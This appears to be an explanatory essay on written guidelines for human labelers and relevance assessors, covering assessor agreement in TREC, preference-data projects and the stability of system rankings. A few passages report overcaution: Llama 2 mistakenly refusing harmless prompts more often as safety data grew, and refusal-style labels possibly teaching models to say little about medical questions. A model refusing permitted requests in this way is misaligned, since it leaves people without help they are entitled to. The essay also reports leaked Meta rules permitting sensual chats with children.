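| Entry test | Test on the manual | Speed and agreement in paid training | Sensitivity, ranking and writing | Spot checks of writing | 75% on comprehension checks | Tests of skills and guidelines |
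| Revision record | Dated public editions | None published | Changes mentioned, not listed | Extra advice sent by chat message | One change described | Changes mentioned, not listed |

Labelers can manage with fewer examples partly because most of them compare answers. Google has to explain where Moderately Meets ends and Highly Meets begins, or two raters will grade the same result differently. A labeler choosing between two answers can ignore that boundary but has to know which of two faults is worse. Google seldom has to tell its raters this because they score relevance and trustworthiness on separate scales.

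The missing revision records matter more for training data. If OpenAI's instructions changed halfway through a project, the reward model learned from labels made under both versions. Removing the labels made under an abandoned rule requires knowing which ones they are.

### One question under two guidelines

Meta's safety tests for Llama 2 include the question "how can I find out if i have cancer?" Suppose a labeler sees two answers to it. Answer A lists common warning signs and screening tests, then adds that people without symptoms can safely wait for their next routine screening. Answer B says only that a chatbot can't diagnose cancer and that the user should see a doctor. A is far more useful, but its advice about waiting could mislead someone with a strong family history of cancer.

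Under the InstructGPT training instructions, the labeler should choose A because helpfulness comes first, but under the evaluation instructions, the labeler should choose B. A is much more helpful and perhaps only slightly more harmful, but the exception for very helpful answers doesn't apply in high-stakes domains such as medical advice.

Sparrow's labelers would judge rule violations and preferences separately. A labeler checking the medical rule would probably report that A breaks it, since telling people they can wait goes beyond general information, but a labeler doing the preference task could still pick A.

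An answer that gave A's information without its reassurance would do well under all of these guidelines, but the labeler doesn't have that option. If the labeler picks B, which tells the user almost nothing, the preference pair records only that B was better. It doesn't record that one sentence in A was the problem. A's model loses one comparison if this happens in an evaluation, but in training, many such choices could teach a model that saying little is the best response to any medical question.

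Meta saw a related effect when it varied the amount of safety data used to train Llama 2. It tested the model on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, which the model treated as a request about drugs. The rate of mistaken refusals ranged from 15% to 27% and rose with the share of safety data.

### Instructions since 2024

Newer open datasets differ widely in how much freedom they give labelers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) recruited 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and told them to follow their own opinions instead of an outside rubric. The researchers published the exact instructions. They wanted to learn how preferences vary, so a labeler who disagreed with everyone else wasn't making a mistake, though the same labeler might have failed OpenAI's paid training in 2020.

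NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, an open dataset from 2024, uses a method closer to Google's. Labelers grade each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Because length has its own scale, a developer can decide separately how much to reward it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes guidelines that vary with the task and with how objective and controversial the question is. The researchers discard a pair if the labeler can't decide between the answers. Labelers may use a search engine and other companies' AI models, under strict rules. OpenAI, by contrast, has fired contractors for having AI do their work. Because projects differ on this, guidelines need to say what help is allowed.

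Much of what the public knows about the instructions companies give labelers comes from workers and leaks. In a Guardian article excerpted on casilli.fr, a GlobalLogic worker described choosing the answer that best fit the guidelines and rating it for any violations. Some prompts came from users and others were synthetic. Occasionally the worker had to try to stump the model.

The magazine Inc. uncovered safety guidelines from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to train models such as Anthropic's Claude. According to Futurism, Surge last updated them in July 2024, and they cover subjects including medical advice, hate speech and violence. Under these guidelines, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people want to push an agenda. It may answer a request for a good joke about gay people if the joke isn't insulting, because the user may want inoffensive humor.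 Surge has labelers judge whether the answer fits a charitable reading of the request. Google similarly tells raters to treat the query "breast" as a question about health or anatomy.

Meta's internal standards, at more than 200 pages, are longer than Google's manual. They define what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behavior when they build and train Meta's AI products. Reuters obtained a leaked copy, which Willison (2025) discussed on his blog, and reported that the rules had allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children and give false medical information. A long, detailed manual can therefore contain very bad rules, and outsiders can't object to them while the manual is secret.

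Companies that supply labelers also advise their clients on writing instructions. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* recommends updating a draft regularly as the first submissions come in. It suggests criteria such as accuracy, completeness and tone. It also says authors must decide whether a scale should have a middle grade. Without one, labelers have to place every answer in the top or bottom half of the scale.

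Some developers go further and write a separate rubric for each prompt. For the earlier question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, a rubric might require a number of days and a warning about leaving rice on the counter. The labeler then checks each point instead of judging the answer by general words like "helpful". This moves much of the judgment to the rubric's writer, and an answer gets no credit for a good point the writer didn't think of.

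### Public principles and private instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave, but these aren't necessarily what a labeler reads. When OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, was new, RTInsights' *OpenAI’s New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* (2024) described it as designed to help labelers and researchers create training data. OpenAI has since given it a broader role. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behavior, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls it a "north star" that OpenAI keeps bringing its systems closer to. It therefore specifies the product, much as Google's manual does for search.

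The Model Spec would be hard to use as labeling instructions without some adaptation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that a model should prioritize OpenAI's instructions, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Most of the guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override. A blunt joke might be a poor answer in a bank's customer service chat and a good one in a comedy app. A labeler who sees only the user's message and two answers can't tell which setting applies, so the task also has to show the developer's instructions.

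Anthropic introduced its constitution approach in 2022 so that a model could replace human labelers in comparing answers for harmlessness, using written principles. It wrote the current constitution mainly for Claude itself to learn from.

Technical reports often leave out the practical details that connect such principles to the data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) looked for these details in Google's reports on its Gemini models. Google says that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but doesn't make clear whether these include preference data. It says only that it tries to choose prompts that cover safety policies and use cases. The survey found nothing specific about how Google screened or trained the labelers, how many preferences it collected, or whether it filtered them, although Google publishes its full instructions for judging search results.

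## Do longer instructions make raters agree more?

*Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012) found that detailed guidelines did not significantly increase agreement. An increase would have been a reason to give preference labelers something closer to Google's manual for search raters, which is far longer than the instructions OpenAI published for InstructGPT.

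### One sentence against five pages

The study used documents from TREC's Legal Track, which covered e-discovery, the search for documents that one side in a lawsuit must hand over to the other. A senior lawyer called the topic authority decided what counted as relevant, and assessors tried to apply that decision to thousands of documents. Search teams could appeal judgments they thought were wrong, and the topic authority ruled on the appeals. The researchers could therefore compare the assessors' judgments with those of the person who wrote the guidelines, as well as with each other's.

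Webber (2012) gave the details in a talk, *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* The general description was one long sentence covering anything about the alteration, destruction, retention or shredding of documents or other evidence. The topic authority wrote the five pages of detailed guidelines after dozens of hours of working with the search teams. These guidelines split the subject into numbered categories and gave sample sentences, such as "Did we ever look at that document storage facility up near Sacramento?"

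The assessors were Toth and Desamito themselves, two high school students working as interns. They judged about 234 documents under each set of instructions. Half the sample was relevant, and most of it consisted of documents whose first judgment a team had appealed, so it was probably harder than average. At the end they went back over batches of both sets together. The figures are Cohen's kappa:

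| | General description | Detailed guidelines | General, after joint review | Detailed, after joint review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toth and Desamito | 0.519 | 0.528 | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Desamito and the official judgments | 0.454 | 0.555 | 0.677 | 0.665 |
| Toth and the official judgments | 0.710 | 0.637 | 0.686 | 0.674 |

The two assessors agreed with each other almost exactly as often with the five pages as without them. Desamito agreed more with the official judgments and Toth agreed less, but neither change was statistically significant. In an earlier trial on another topic, with about 80 documents per set, both assessors agreed less with the official judgments when they had the detailed instructions. This suggested that detail might even hurt, but those changes were not significant either.

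The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, such as a gain of 0.05 or 0.10 in kappa. Webber calculated that 215 documents per set would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23, roughly a rise from 0.52 to 0.75. The experiment also had only two assessors, one topic and one set of guidelines, and more documents would not make up for that. Webber acknowledged this and concluded only that the detail had brought no major improvement in this case.

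### Careless mistakes and real differences

Webber's two possible explanations were that nobody can fully put an idea of relevance into writing, or that people can't keep that many instructions in mind. In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) had already found evidence for a simpler explanation. Grossman was the topic authority for the shredding topic.

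In the 2009 Legal Track, law students and contract attorneys judged 49,285 documents on seven topics. Search teams appealed 2,976 of these judgments and won 89% of the appeals. Grossman and Cormack expected the overturned judgments to be mostly borderline cases. When they reread a sample, they considered the topic authority clearly right about nearly 90% of the documents and clearly wrong about roughly 5%, with only about 5% arguable. One attorney had marked as irrelevant an email whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". An assessor can see that this email is about shredding without detailed guidelines, and longer ones wouldn't help an assessor who was skimming.

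That sample probably contains more than its share of obvious mistakes, because teams had good reason to appeal the judgments they expected to overturn. Later evidence also suggests that many of these documents were difficult to judge. Wang (2011), in *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*, had eight students judge documents from the Legal Track. On one topic, kappa between pairs of students ranged from 0.26 to 0.77 for ordinary documents, but from -0.02 to 0.47 for documents whose first judgment the topic authority had overturned. If the original assessors had made mistakes at random, new readers should have found those documents no harder than the rest. When Grossman reconsidered ten documents on which Cormack had doubted or disputed her ruling, she clearly repeated her earlier decision on only five.

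Professional training made little difference. Wang's four law students and four library and information science students all got the same guidelines and 100 documents on each of four topics. Both groups correctly identified 65% of the relevant documents, while the law students recognized 88% of the irrelevant ones and the library students 82%. Chandar, Webber and Carterette reviewed such work in *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement* and concluded that legally trained assessors were no more reliable than untrained ones on e-discovery tasks.

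The kappas of Webber's interns can't be fairly compared with those of the official assessors, who had legal training. Under the detailed guidelines, the interns' kappas with the topic authority were 0.555 and 0.637, while the official assessors' was 0.320. But kappa depends on the proportion of relevant documents, and half of the interns' documents were relevant, far more than in the full set.

Expertise may matter more in other tasks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in text, and experts agreed with one another more than non-experts did. At the end of the project, Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.405 for the experts and 0.286 for the non-experts.

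Wang's students did value their guidelines. They all considered a topic about accounting rules the easiest of the four, because its guidelines listed key terms to look for. They judged about 43 documents an hour on it, compared with 24 to 27 on the others, and often judged documents correctly without feeling they understood them. The list may not be the only reason, since this topic's sample included no overturned judgments.

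Detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement when people start out with different standards. In one test, 20 people used only a short definition to decide whether 200 Twitter posts were hate speech, and reached a kappa of 0.15. Another 20 people judged the same posts with detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. People have different ideas of what counts as hateful, and a written rule can settle many of those differences. There is less to settle about shredding, because nearly everybody already knows what it is. So an author who wants more agreement should first find out why labelers disagree. More rules can help if labelers are weighing safety against usefulness differently, but probably won't if they are skipping the second half of each answer.

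### Making people quote their evidence

Changing the task may reduce carelessness more than lengthening the instructions does. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, to judge the relevance of 700 web pages to TREC search requests. In one version, workers chose a grade on a four-point scale. In another, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support the grade. The researchers collected five judgments of each page in each version.

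The quotations raised agreement on whether a page was relevant from 0.61 to 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two judges. Accuracy also improved. A single worker's judgment matched TREC's 80% of the time with a quotation and 65% without one. Combining five workers' judgments narrowed the gap, to 92% against 86%. The researchers got these gains without looking at the quotations. When they kept only judgments whose quotations resembled another worker's, the combined accuracy reached 96%.

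Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds when they had to copy out a quotation and 27 when they didn't, though the difference was larger when they started. Both versions paid five cents. Some of the improvement may also come from who did the work, since workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks and careless ones have little reason to copy out passages for the same pay.

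In a third version, a reviewer saw the first worker's grade and quotation and could change the grade. Kappa among reviewers rose to 0.85, but they all started from the same grade, which would tend to make them agree. The accuracy figure is more convincing, with one worker plus one reviewer matching TREC 85% of the time.

McDonnell and colleagues had begun with much longer instructions that showed which pages belonged in each grade and why. Workers disliked having to read them and said the strict but ambiguous definitions left them unsure which grade to give a page. The researchers tried to clarify the difficult cases, but every new batch of pages produced more. They eventually gave the grades plain names such as "Probably Relevant" and cut the instructions to a minimum. They didn't run a controlled comparison of the two versions. Casual workers paid by the page also have less patience for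 a manual than Google's raters, who must pass a test on theirs.

Asking for evidence seems to add little time to preference labeling too. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), labelers marked the parts of each answer they liked and disliked. This took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for only choosing a winner. The difference was probably small because the answers were long and the questions hard, so labelers had to read closely anyway. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) asked labelers to justify their choices in one or two sentences, and they wrote an average of 215 characters. The average was 483 in an earlier dataset with no length limit.

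### Comparing instead of grading

How much raters agree also depends on whether they grade each result or choose the better of two. Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, tested this with six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages. The employees judged results for 51 queries, sometimes grading each page as Bad, Fair, Good, Excellent or Perfect, and sometimes choosing the better of two pages. The guidelines were the same for both tasks, so they can't account for the difference in agreement.

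The middle grades were especially unreliable. When one assessor called a page Good, a second assessor did so only 29% of the time and was more likely to call it Fair. When one assessor preferred one of two pages, a second assessor agreed about 76% of the time.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because there are five grades and only two pages to choose from. So the researchers converted the grades into preferences, treating a page graded Good as preferred to one graded Fair. Agreement on these preferences was about 66%. But many pairs had equal grades, and the researchers broke those ties at random, which lowers agreement. If they had assumed that assessors would agree on more than 80% of the ties, agreement would have been higher for grading than for choosing between pages.

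Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 2.9 seconds against 6.3 for a grade. Assessors had often seen one of the two pages already, but even when a page was new, a comparison took 3.9 seconds.

The drawback of comparing pages is that it takes more judgments than grading them. Grading 15 pages takes about a minute and a half at the median speed, while comparing every pair takes 105 judgments, or about five minutes. Carterette and colleagues found that an assessor who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C more than 99% of the time, so software could infer many of the answers. Once the software also stopped showing pages already marked Bad, about 40 comparisons were enough.

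The researchers reduced the number to about 15 by choosing the most informative pairs and stopping as soon as one search engine's lead was certain. Stopping early suits measurement better than training. They pointed out that someone who needs all the judgments to train a ranking algorithm may not want to do it.

Later research mostly supports comparison. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites seven works to support the claim that raters agree more when they compare documents than when they grade them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found a modest advantage for comparison when experts judged aesthetic quality. This may be because people who use a rating scale differently can still agree on which picture is better. On a scale of 1 to 5, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave the extreme scores, 1 and 5, only 10% of the time,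 while another gave them 81% of the time.

A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good. A rater who prefers one dangerous answer to another still produces a preference pair. A project that needs to know whether answers are acceptable must also collect grades or yes-or-no judgments.

The right level of detail also depends on which quality raters are judging. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), medical experts evaluated answers to clinical questions either as a whole or sentence by sentence. Working sentence by sentence suited judgments of correctness, but the experts found it harder when context mattered.

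### Agreement rates in preference data

The best-known early preference projects reported agreement rates that look easy to compare:

| Project | Whose choices the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Labelers who produced training data, with each other | 72.6% |
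| InstructGPT, 2022 | Labelers who produced none, with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Workers with researchers | About 63% |

If each answer in a pair wins half the time, OpenAI's 77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54, and Anthropic's 63% to about 0.26. OpenAI instructed its labelers much more closely than Anthropic did, which may have produced the higher agreement, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

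The figures don't support that conclusion, because too much else differed. OpenAI's summary labelers compared short summaries, whereas Anthropic's workers compared replies in their own conversations. A researcher reading such a conversation afterwards can't know exactly what the worker wanted. Agreement also depends on the answers being compared. People agree more readily when one is plainly better, and two replies from the same model can be nearly identical. OpenAI's screening of labelers has no simple relationship to agreement either. The InstructGPT labelers who produced no training data skipped the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more than those who had passed it.

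Comparing finished projects can easily make detailed guidelines look harmful, because harder tasks tend to need longer guidelines. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports guideline length and agreement for five labeling projects. The project with the longest guidelines (27,529 characters) had the lowest agreement, with at least four of five people choosing the same label for only 44.8% of items. The project with the shortest guidelines (3,907 characters) had the highest, at 89.9%. But items averaged 2,700 characters in the first project and only 32 in the second, so the first task was probably harder.

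People don't always agree with themselves, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The instructions deliberately left the criteria open, so more specific ones might have made people more consistent. Still, if labelers change their choices this often, low agreement between two of them doesn't prove that they hold different values.

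Carterette and colleagues found something similar in search. When one assessor "definitely" preferred a page, another preferred the same page 81% to 87% of the time, compared with about 72% for ordinary preferences. But the second assessor said "definitely" in no more than a quarter of those cases. This suggests that in projects that train on preference strength, as Llama 2 did, labelers are more likely to share strong preferences, but the threshold for "significantly better" may depend heavily on the labeler.

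### Changing only the guidelines

A cleaner test has the same people judge the same kind of items under different guidelines. *RubricBench* (2026) did this with rubrics for individual prompts. Annotators chose the better of two answers using a rubric written either by people or by Google's Gemini. They chose correctly 92.0% of the time with the human rubrics and 61.0% with Gemini's. The benchmark's correct answers probably reflect the same standard as its human rubrics, which would favor those rubrics. Even so, the result shows that a rubric's content can strongly affect the choices of the people using it.

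Most recent experiments of this kind use language models as judges, because a model can judge the same items again with no memory of the earlier instructions. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), models checked answers for statements that the source text didn't support. Without a checklist, they passed 80.6% of the faithful answers and caught 88.1% of the faulty ones. With ten checks, they caught 95.0% of the faulty answers but passed only 41.2% of the faithful ones, presumably because each added check was another way for an answer to fail. When the same ten checks were written as a single paragraph, the models passed 75.0% of the faithful answers. The layout of a guideline can evidently matter as much as its length, at least for models.

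*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) recommends adding examples and context to rubrics for essay grading. It also reports that models mostly agreed better with human graders when they scored each criterion separately.

*AIR* (2025) measured the effect on training instead, by varying only how models annotated preference data and then testing the language models trained on that data. Models trained on basic scores of single answers performed better than those trained on comparisons made with detailed guidance and explanations. The format that gets the most agreement from human assessors may therefore not produce the best training data.

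With human labelers, researchers more often revise the guidelines as they go and report agreement before and after. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators identified arguments with unstated premises. Over four rounds of revision, alpha rose from 0.100 to 0.412, most sharply after a new rule narrowed what the missing premise could be about. The annotators had also gained practice and moved on to new texts. Practice may not explain much of the gain, since it raised overall alpha only from 0.319 to 0.327 in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, though that study used a different task.

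### Agreeing on the wrong standard

Better guidelines don't always raise agreement. For *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of clinical trial results, average kappa was 0.748 under the first version of the guidelines and 0.738 under the second, though the two were measured on different texts. The researchers still considered the second version's changes crucial.

Their view makes sense if guidelines mainly serve to decide which standard people apply. For example, InstructGPT's labelers could agree with each other 75% of the time under both the training and the evaluation priorities, yet choose opposite answers to the same medical question depending on which priorities they followed. The agreement rate alone wouldn't show which ones they had used.

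When guidelines leave the criteria open, labelers choose their own. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many preference projects give labelers little guidance on how to judge answers and rely on the reward model to learn the relevant factors from their choices. But even experts sometimes judge citations by lazy shortcuts, and a reward model can learn those too. An author who wants labelers to open the cited source and check it has to put that in the guidelines.

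Webber's experiment suggests that raters may not absorb a written standard. The five pages of instructions didn't significantly improve the interns' agreement with the topic authority, who had written them. Perhaps the one-sentence description already conveyed most of what the topic authority meant, or perhaps the interns didn't take in the rest.

The joint review shows that raters can agree closely with each other without agreeing as closely with the official judgments. After going over the documents together, Toth and Desamito agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.992 and 0.950. But their agreement with the official judgments was between 0.665 and 0.686, about the same as Toth's when working alone. Desamito's agreement with the official judgments had improved, possibly just from adopting Toth's view.

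A bad rule can also make labelers agree more. Suppose guidelines tell them to prefer whichever answer has more citations. Citations are easy to count, so labelers will agree nearly every time, but they will prefer an answer with six invented sources to one with two real ones. *RubricBench* describes a less obvious case, in which a model-generated rubric put following the user's literal instructions above safety and so favored an answer that broke the content policy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the rubrics for a panel of model judges made the models agree more with one another, but no more with people.

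## If TREC assessors disagree, why do system rankings hold?

Even with good guidelines, assessors disagree about the relevance of many documents. Critics of test collections have long argued that relevance judgments vary too much to be a sound basis for evaluation, since the top-ranked system may just be the one that suited the assessor. Researchers have tested this by having other people judge the same documents and checking whether the systems still rank in the same order.

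In 1968, Lesk and Salton tested whether assessor disagreement changes system rankings, using 48 queries and 1,268 abstracts. The person who wrote each query and a subject expert both judged the abstracts. The overlap between their judgments was only about 0.30, but three versions of a search engine ranked in the same order whichever judgments the researchers used. Burgin reached the same conclusion in 1992 with another small collection, where overlap was 0.49.

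### Judging TREC-4 again

Voorhees (1998) ran a much larger test on TREC-4, the 1995 round of the conference, and described it at greater length in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). Each topic's author had already judged its documents. For each topic, two more TREC assessors then judged a sample of at most 200 documents the author had called relevant and 200 the author had called irrelevant. Fourteen assessors took part, according to *Experiment 1*, a NIST slide about the study. Voorhees dropped one topic because an assessor had found nothing relevant to it, which left 48 topics with three sets of judgments each.

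The topic's author had an average overlap of 0.421 with one of the other assessors and 0.494 with the second. The average overlap among all three was 0.301. On Topic 219, the author judged 133 documents relevant. One of the other assessors rejected 78 of them, and the second rejected all 133 but accepted a different document, so the three didn't agree on any relevant document.

Even these figures overstate how much the assessors agreed. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that the sample included about 91% of the documents the topic author had accepted but only 14% of those the topic author had rejected. The new assessors would probably have accepted some of the documents they never saw. Adjusting for this lowers the two overlaps to 0.295 and 0.350.

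Voorhees also expressed the disagreement as search performance. If a search returned exactly the documents one assessor judged relevant, a second assessor would accept about 65% of them, and they would include about 65% of the documents the second assessor judged relevant. Voorhees took this as a practical upper limit on how well a search system could do.

To find out whether the disagreement affected the ranking, she built new sets of judgments by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic. She drew 100,000 of the 3^48 (about 8 × 10^22) possible sets at random and ranked the systems by mean average precision under each. She also tried two extreme sets. In one, a document counted as relevant if any assessor had accepted it, and in the other, only if all three had.

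The scores changed considerably, with the highest more than 0.05 above the lowest for most systems. But the order of the systems hardly changed, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings. The main TREC-4 task had 33 systems, or 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.938 means that two rankings ordered roughly 16 pairs differently.

Voorhees found similar correlations when she used other query sets, measures and groups of assessors, and when she replaced one person's judgments with a group's combined opinion. For TREC-6, she used judgments from a University of Waterloo team that had a different background from NIST's assessors and had judged documents while developing its own searches. The team's judgments had an overlap of 0.328 with the official ones, but both sets led to essentially the same comparison of systems.

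She did leave out TREC-6 topics with fewer than five relevant documents, because their scores are unstable. If a topic has only one relevant document, ranking it second instead of first halves a system's average precision, from 1 to 0.5.

Most labeling projects split the work among many people, so it also matters whether dividing a topic among several assessors changes the system ranking. Trotman and Jenkinson tested this in 2007 and found that it hardly did. The mean Spearman correlation, a measure similar to Kendall's tau, was 0.986, where 1 means identical rankings.

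### Why the order survives

Changing the assessor tends to move all the systems' scores in the same direction. If a strict assessor rejects a document that every system ranked highly, every system loses credit for it. The table gives invented average precision scores for three systems under two assessors, the second stricter than the first.

| System | Mean over 50 topics, first assessor | Mean over 50 topics, second assessor | One topic, first assessor | One topic, second assessor |
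|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Z | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Over 50 topics, the stricter second assessor lowers the three means by 0.06 or 0.07, but X still beats Y, and Y still beats Z. Comparing X's 0.27 from the second assessor with Y's 0.29 from the first would wrongly suggest that Y was better. On the single topic, X and Y swap ranks, perhaps because the second assessor rejected an article that only X had found.

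Assessors' quirks mostly cancel when researchers average over many topics. Suppose that changing the assessor typically shifts the gap between two systems' scores by about 0.10 on a single topic, in either direction. If the shifts are independent across topics, the typical shift in the average gap is 0.10 divided by the square root of the number of topics. Over 50 topics, that is about 0.014. A real gap of 0.05 would almost never reverse, but a gap of 0.01 would reverse about one time in four. Over 500 topics, the typical shift would be about 0.004, and the system ahead by 0.01 would usually stay ahead.

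Which documents people disagree about also matters. Documents that all three TREC-4 assessors judged relevant tended to rank higher than those only one judged relevant. Average precision gives the most weight to the top of the list, so undisputed documents strongly influence the score. Lesk and Salton had explained their own result in much the same way.

But assessors also disagree about highly ranked documents. Chandar and colleagues note that when an assessor rejects a document that most systems ranked highly, a second assessor is relatively likely to disagree. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* used the TREC-4 judgments to simulate new assessors. System rankings were less stable when the simulated disagreements depended on where systems had ranked a document than when they ignored rank. Assuming that disagreements are random therefore probably makes system rankings look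 somewhat more stable than they are.

### When errors don't cancel

Averaging over topics removes only errors that favor different systems on different topics. Suppose a hurried assessor accepts any document that contains the words of the query. This helps systems that match keywords and hurts systems that can recognize the same idea in other words. If it gives the keyword systems an extra 0.03 on every topic, their average will be 0.03 too high whether there are 50 topics or 5,000.

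The choice of documents to judge can have the same effect. Buckley and colleagues studied a large TREC collection in which most of the known relevant documents contained a word from the topic's title. One unusual system found many relevant documents without title words. If it hadn't contributed to the pool, those documents would have counted as irrelevant, and the system would have scored poorly. Voorhees advises in her slides that a small, fair set of judgments is always preferable to a larger one that may be biased.

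*The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) examined what happens when some assessors make large, systematic errors. This was a concern because test builders had begun to recruit assessors on Mechanical Turk, where quality is harder to control. The study used the methods of TREC's Million Query track, which covers many more topics with far fewer judgments on each. That approach is usually sensible because topics are the largest source of variation in such experiments. Carterette and Soboroff found that averages were robust, but assessor errors could have a large effect on the ranking of systems.

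In their simulations, conservative assessors, who accept too few documents, left the ranking stable, while liberal ones, who accept too many, disrupted it. This is probably because irrelevant documents greatly outnumber relevant ones. In the TREC-4 pools, topic authors accepted only about 8% of documents. Suppose a pool has 1,000 documents, of which 80 are relevant. A conservative assessor who misses half of these still accepts 40 documents, all relevant. A liberal assessor who finds all 80 but also accepts a tenth of the other 920 adds 92 irrelevant ones, so more than half of the documents that earn credit are irrelevant.

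Assessors' lack of expertise can also change system rankings. Bailey and colleagues (2008) compared three groups of judges on TREC's Enterprise track. Two groups were subject experts, one of which also knew the documents well, and their judgments produced similar rankings. The third group were motivated non-experts, and their judgments produced a different ranking. Voorhees's result therefore supports replacing one competent assessor with another, but it doesn't show that non-experts can replace them.

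Rankings are also less stable when people help produce a system's results. In TREC's Legal Track, correcting assessors' mistakes greatly changed how systems compared. Teams there often put a lot of human work into their searches, including judging documents to train their software. A team tends to score better when the assessor interprets the topic the same way it did, so changing the assessor affects some systems' scores more than others'.

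### TREC 2019, judged again

Modern search systems are trained on human judgments, and modern test collections give assessors less information than older ones did. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on the 2019 Deep Learning track. The track's 43 topics are real queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing, with no description of what the searcher wanted. The documents are passages averaging about 30 words, and assessors grade each on a four-point scale from non-relevant to perfectly relevant.

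The new assessors were eight academics who study search, two to each topic. They judged every passage that had originally received more than the lowest grade, plus a sample of the rest, averaging 1,125 judgments each. They had the original grade descriptions and knew that someone had already judged the passages, but they didn't see those judgments.

The original and new assessors agreed poorly. Cohen's kappa between their judgments ranged from 0.28 to 0.31 across four groups of topics on whether a passage was relevant, and from 0.11 to 0.19 on the four relevance grades. The new assessors agreed somewhat better with one another, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.47 on whether a passage was relevant. They may have shared habits that the original assessors did not.

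Much of the disagreement came from the queries. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one assessor imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect a sibling. The other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the specific connection between the two conditions, and so rejected nearly every passage. Both readings are reasonable. For "is cdg airport in main paris", the assessors agreed on what a perfect answer would contain, but only one accepted passages that merely placed the airport near Paris.

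Parry and colleagues later gave assessors written descriptions of the searcher's purpose for three queries. The most difficult query still caused the most disagreement. The researchers concluded that the query's ambiguity was the largest factor, whichever description assessors used.

The system rankings still held up well. Like Voorhees, the researchers combined the judgments in many ways, drawing 10,000 samples. They scored systems with nDCG@10, which gives more credit for results with better grades and higher positions among the first ten. The best possible score is 1. The mean tau with the official ranking was 0.897 for samples that mixed original and new judgments, and 0.879 for those that used only new ones. A tau of 0.879 means that about one pair of systems in 17 changed order. Both values are lower than the 0.938 from TREC-4, but close to the 0.890 that Parry and colleagues cite from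 Voorhees's work.

Systems that match keywords mostly kept their places. The largest swings came from systems that used large language models to reorder results, or that had learned to imitate such models. One system that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a keyword search fell significantly in the ranking. The newer systems' greater sensitivity to the change suggests that assessors' readings aren't interchangeable for comparing systems.

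### When a test collection expires

Parry and colleagues suspect that some of these systems have adapted to the official judgments. This can happen without anyone training on the test answers, because researchers try many designs and keep the ones that score well on a popular collection. They then train new systems to copy the output of the best ones. Over several rounds, the systems may come to share the original assessors' reading of an ambiguous query. The organizers had warned against repeatedly tuning systems on the collection, but it remained a standard test.

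The researchers also estimated how high a system could reasonably score. They treated the new assessors as a search system, ranking passages by the average of the two grades each had received. That ranking scored 0.81 against the original judgments. The leading automatic systems score between 0.78 and 0.80, so the test can no longer clearly separate them from people or from each other. The researchers knew of no system above 0.81 and suggested that a higher-scoring one might be fitting the labels. Beyond that point, a higher score may not mean a better search engine, and the collection would no longer work as a test.

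The evidence for overfitting is suggestive but indirect. Language models that reorder a whole list can be sensitive to its initial order, which may explain why the GPT-4o system fell when it started from a keyword search but was more stable when it started from a better search. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to imitate larger ones, often rose under the new judgments, which is hard to explain if imitation always leads to overfitting.

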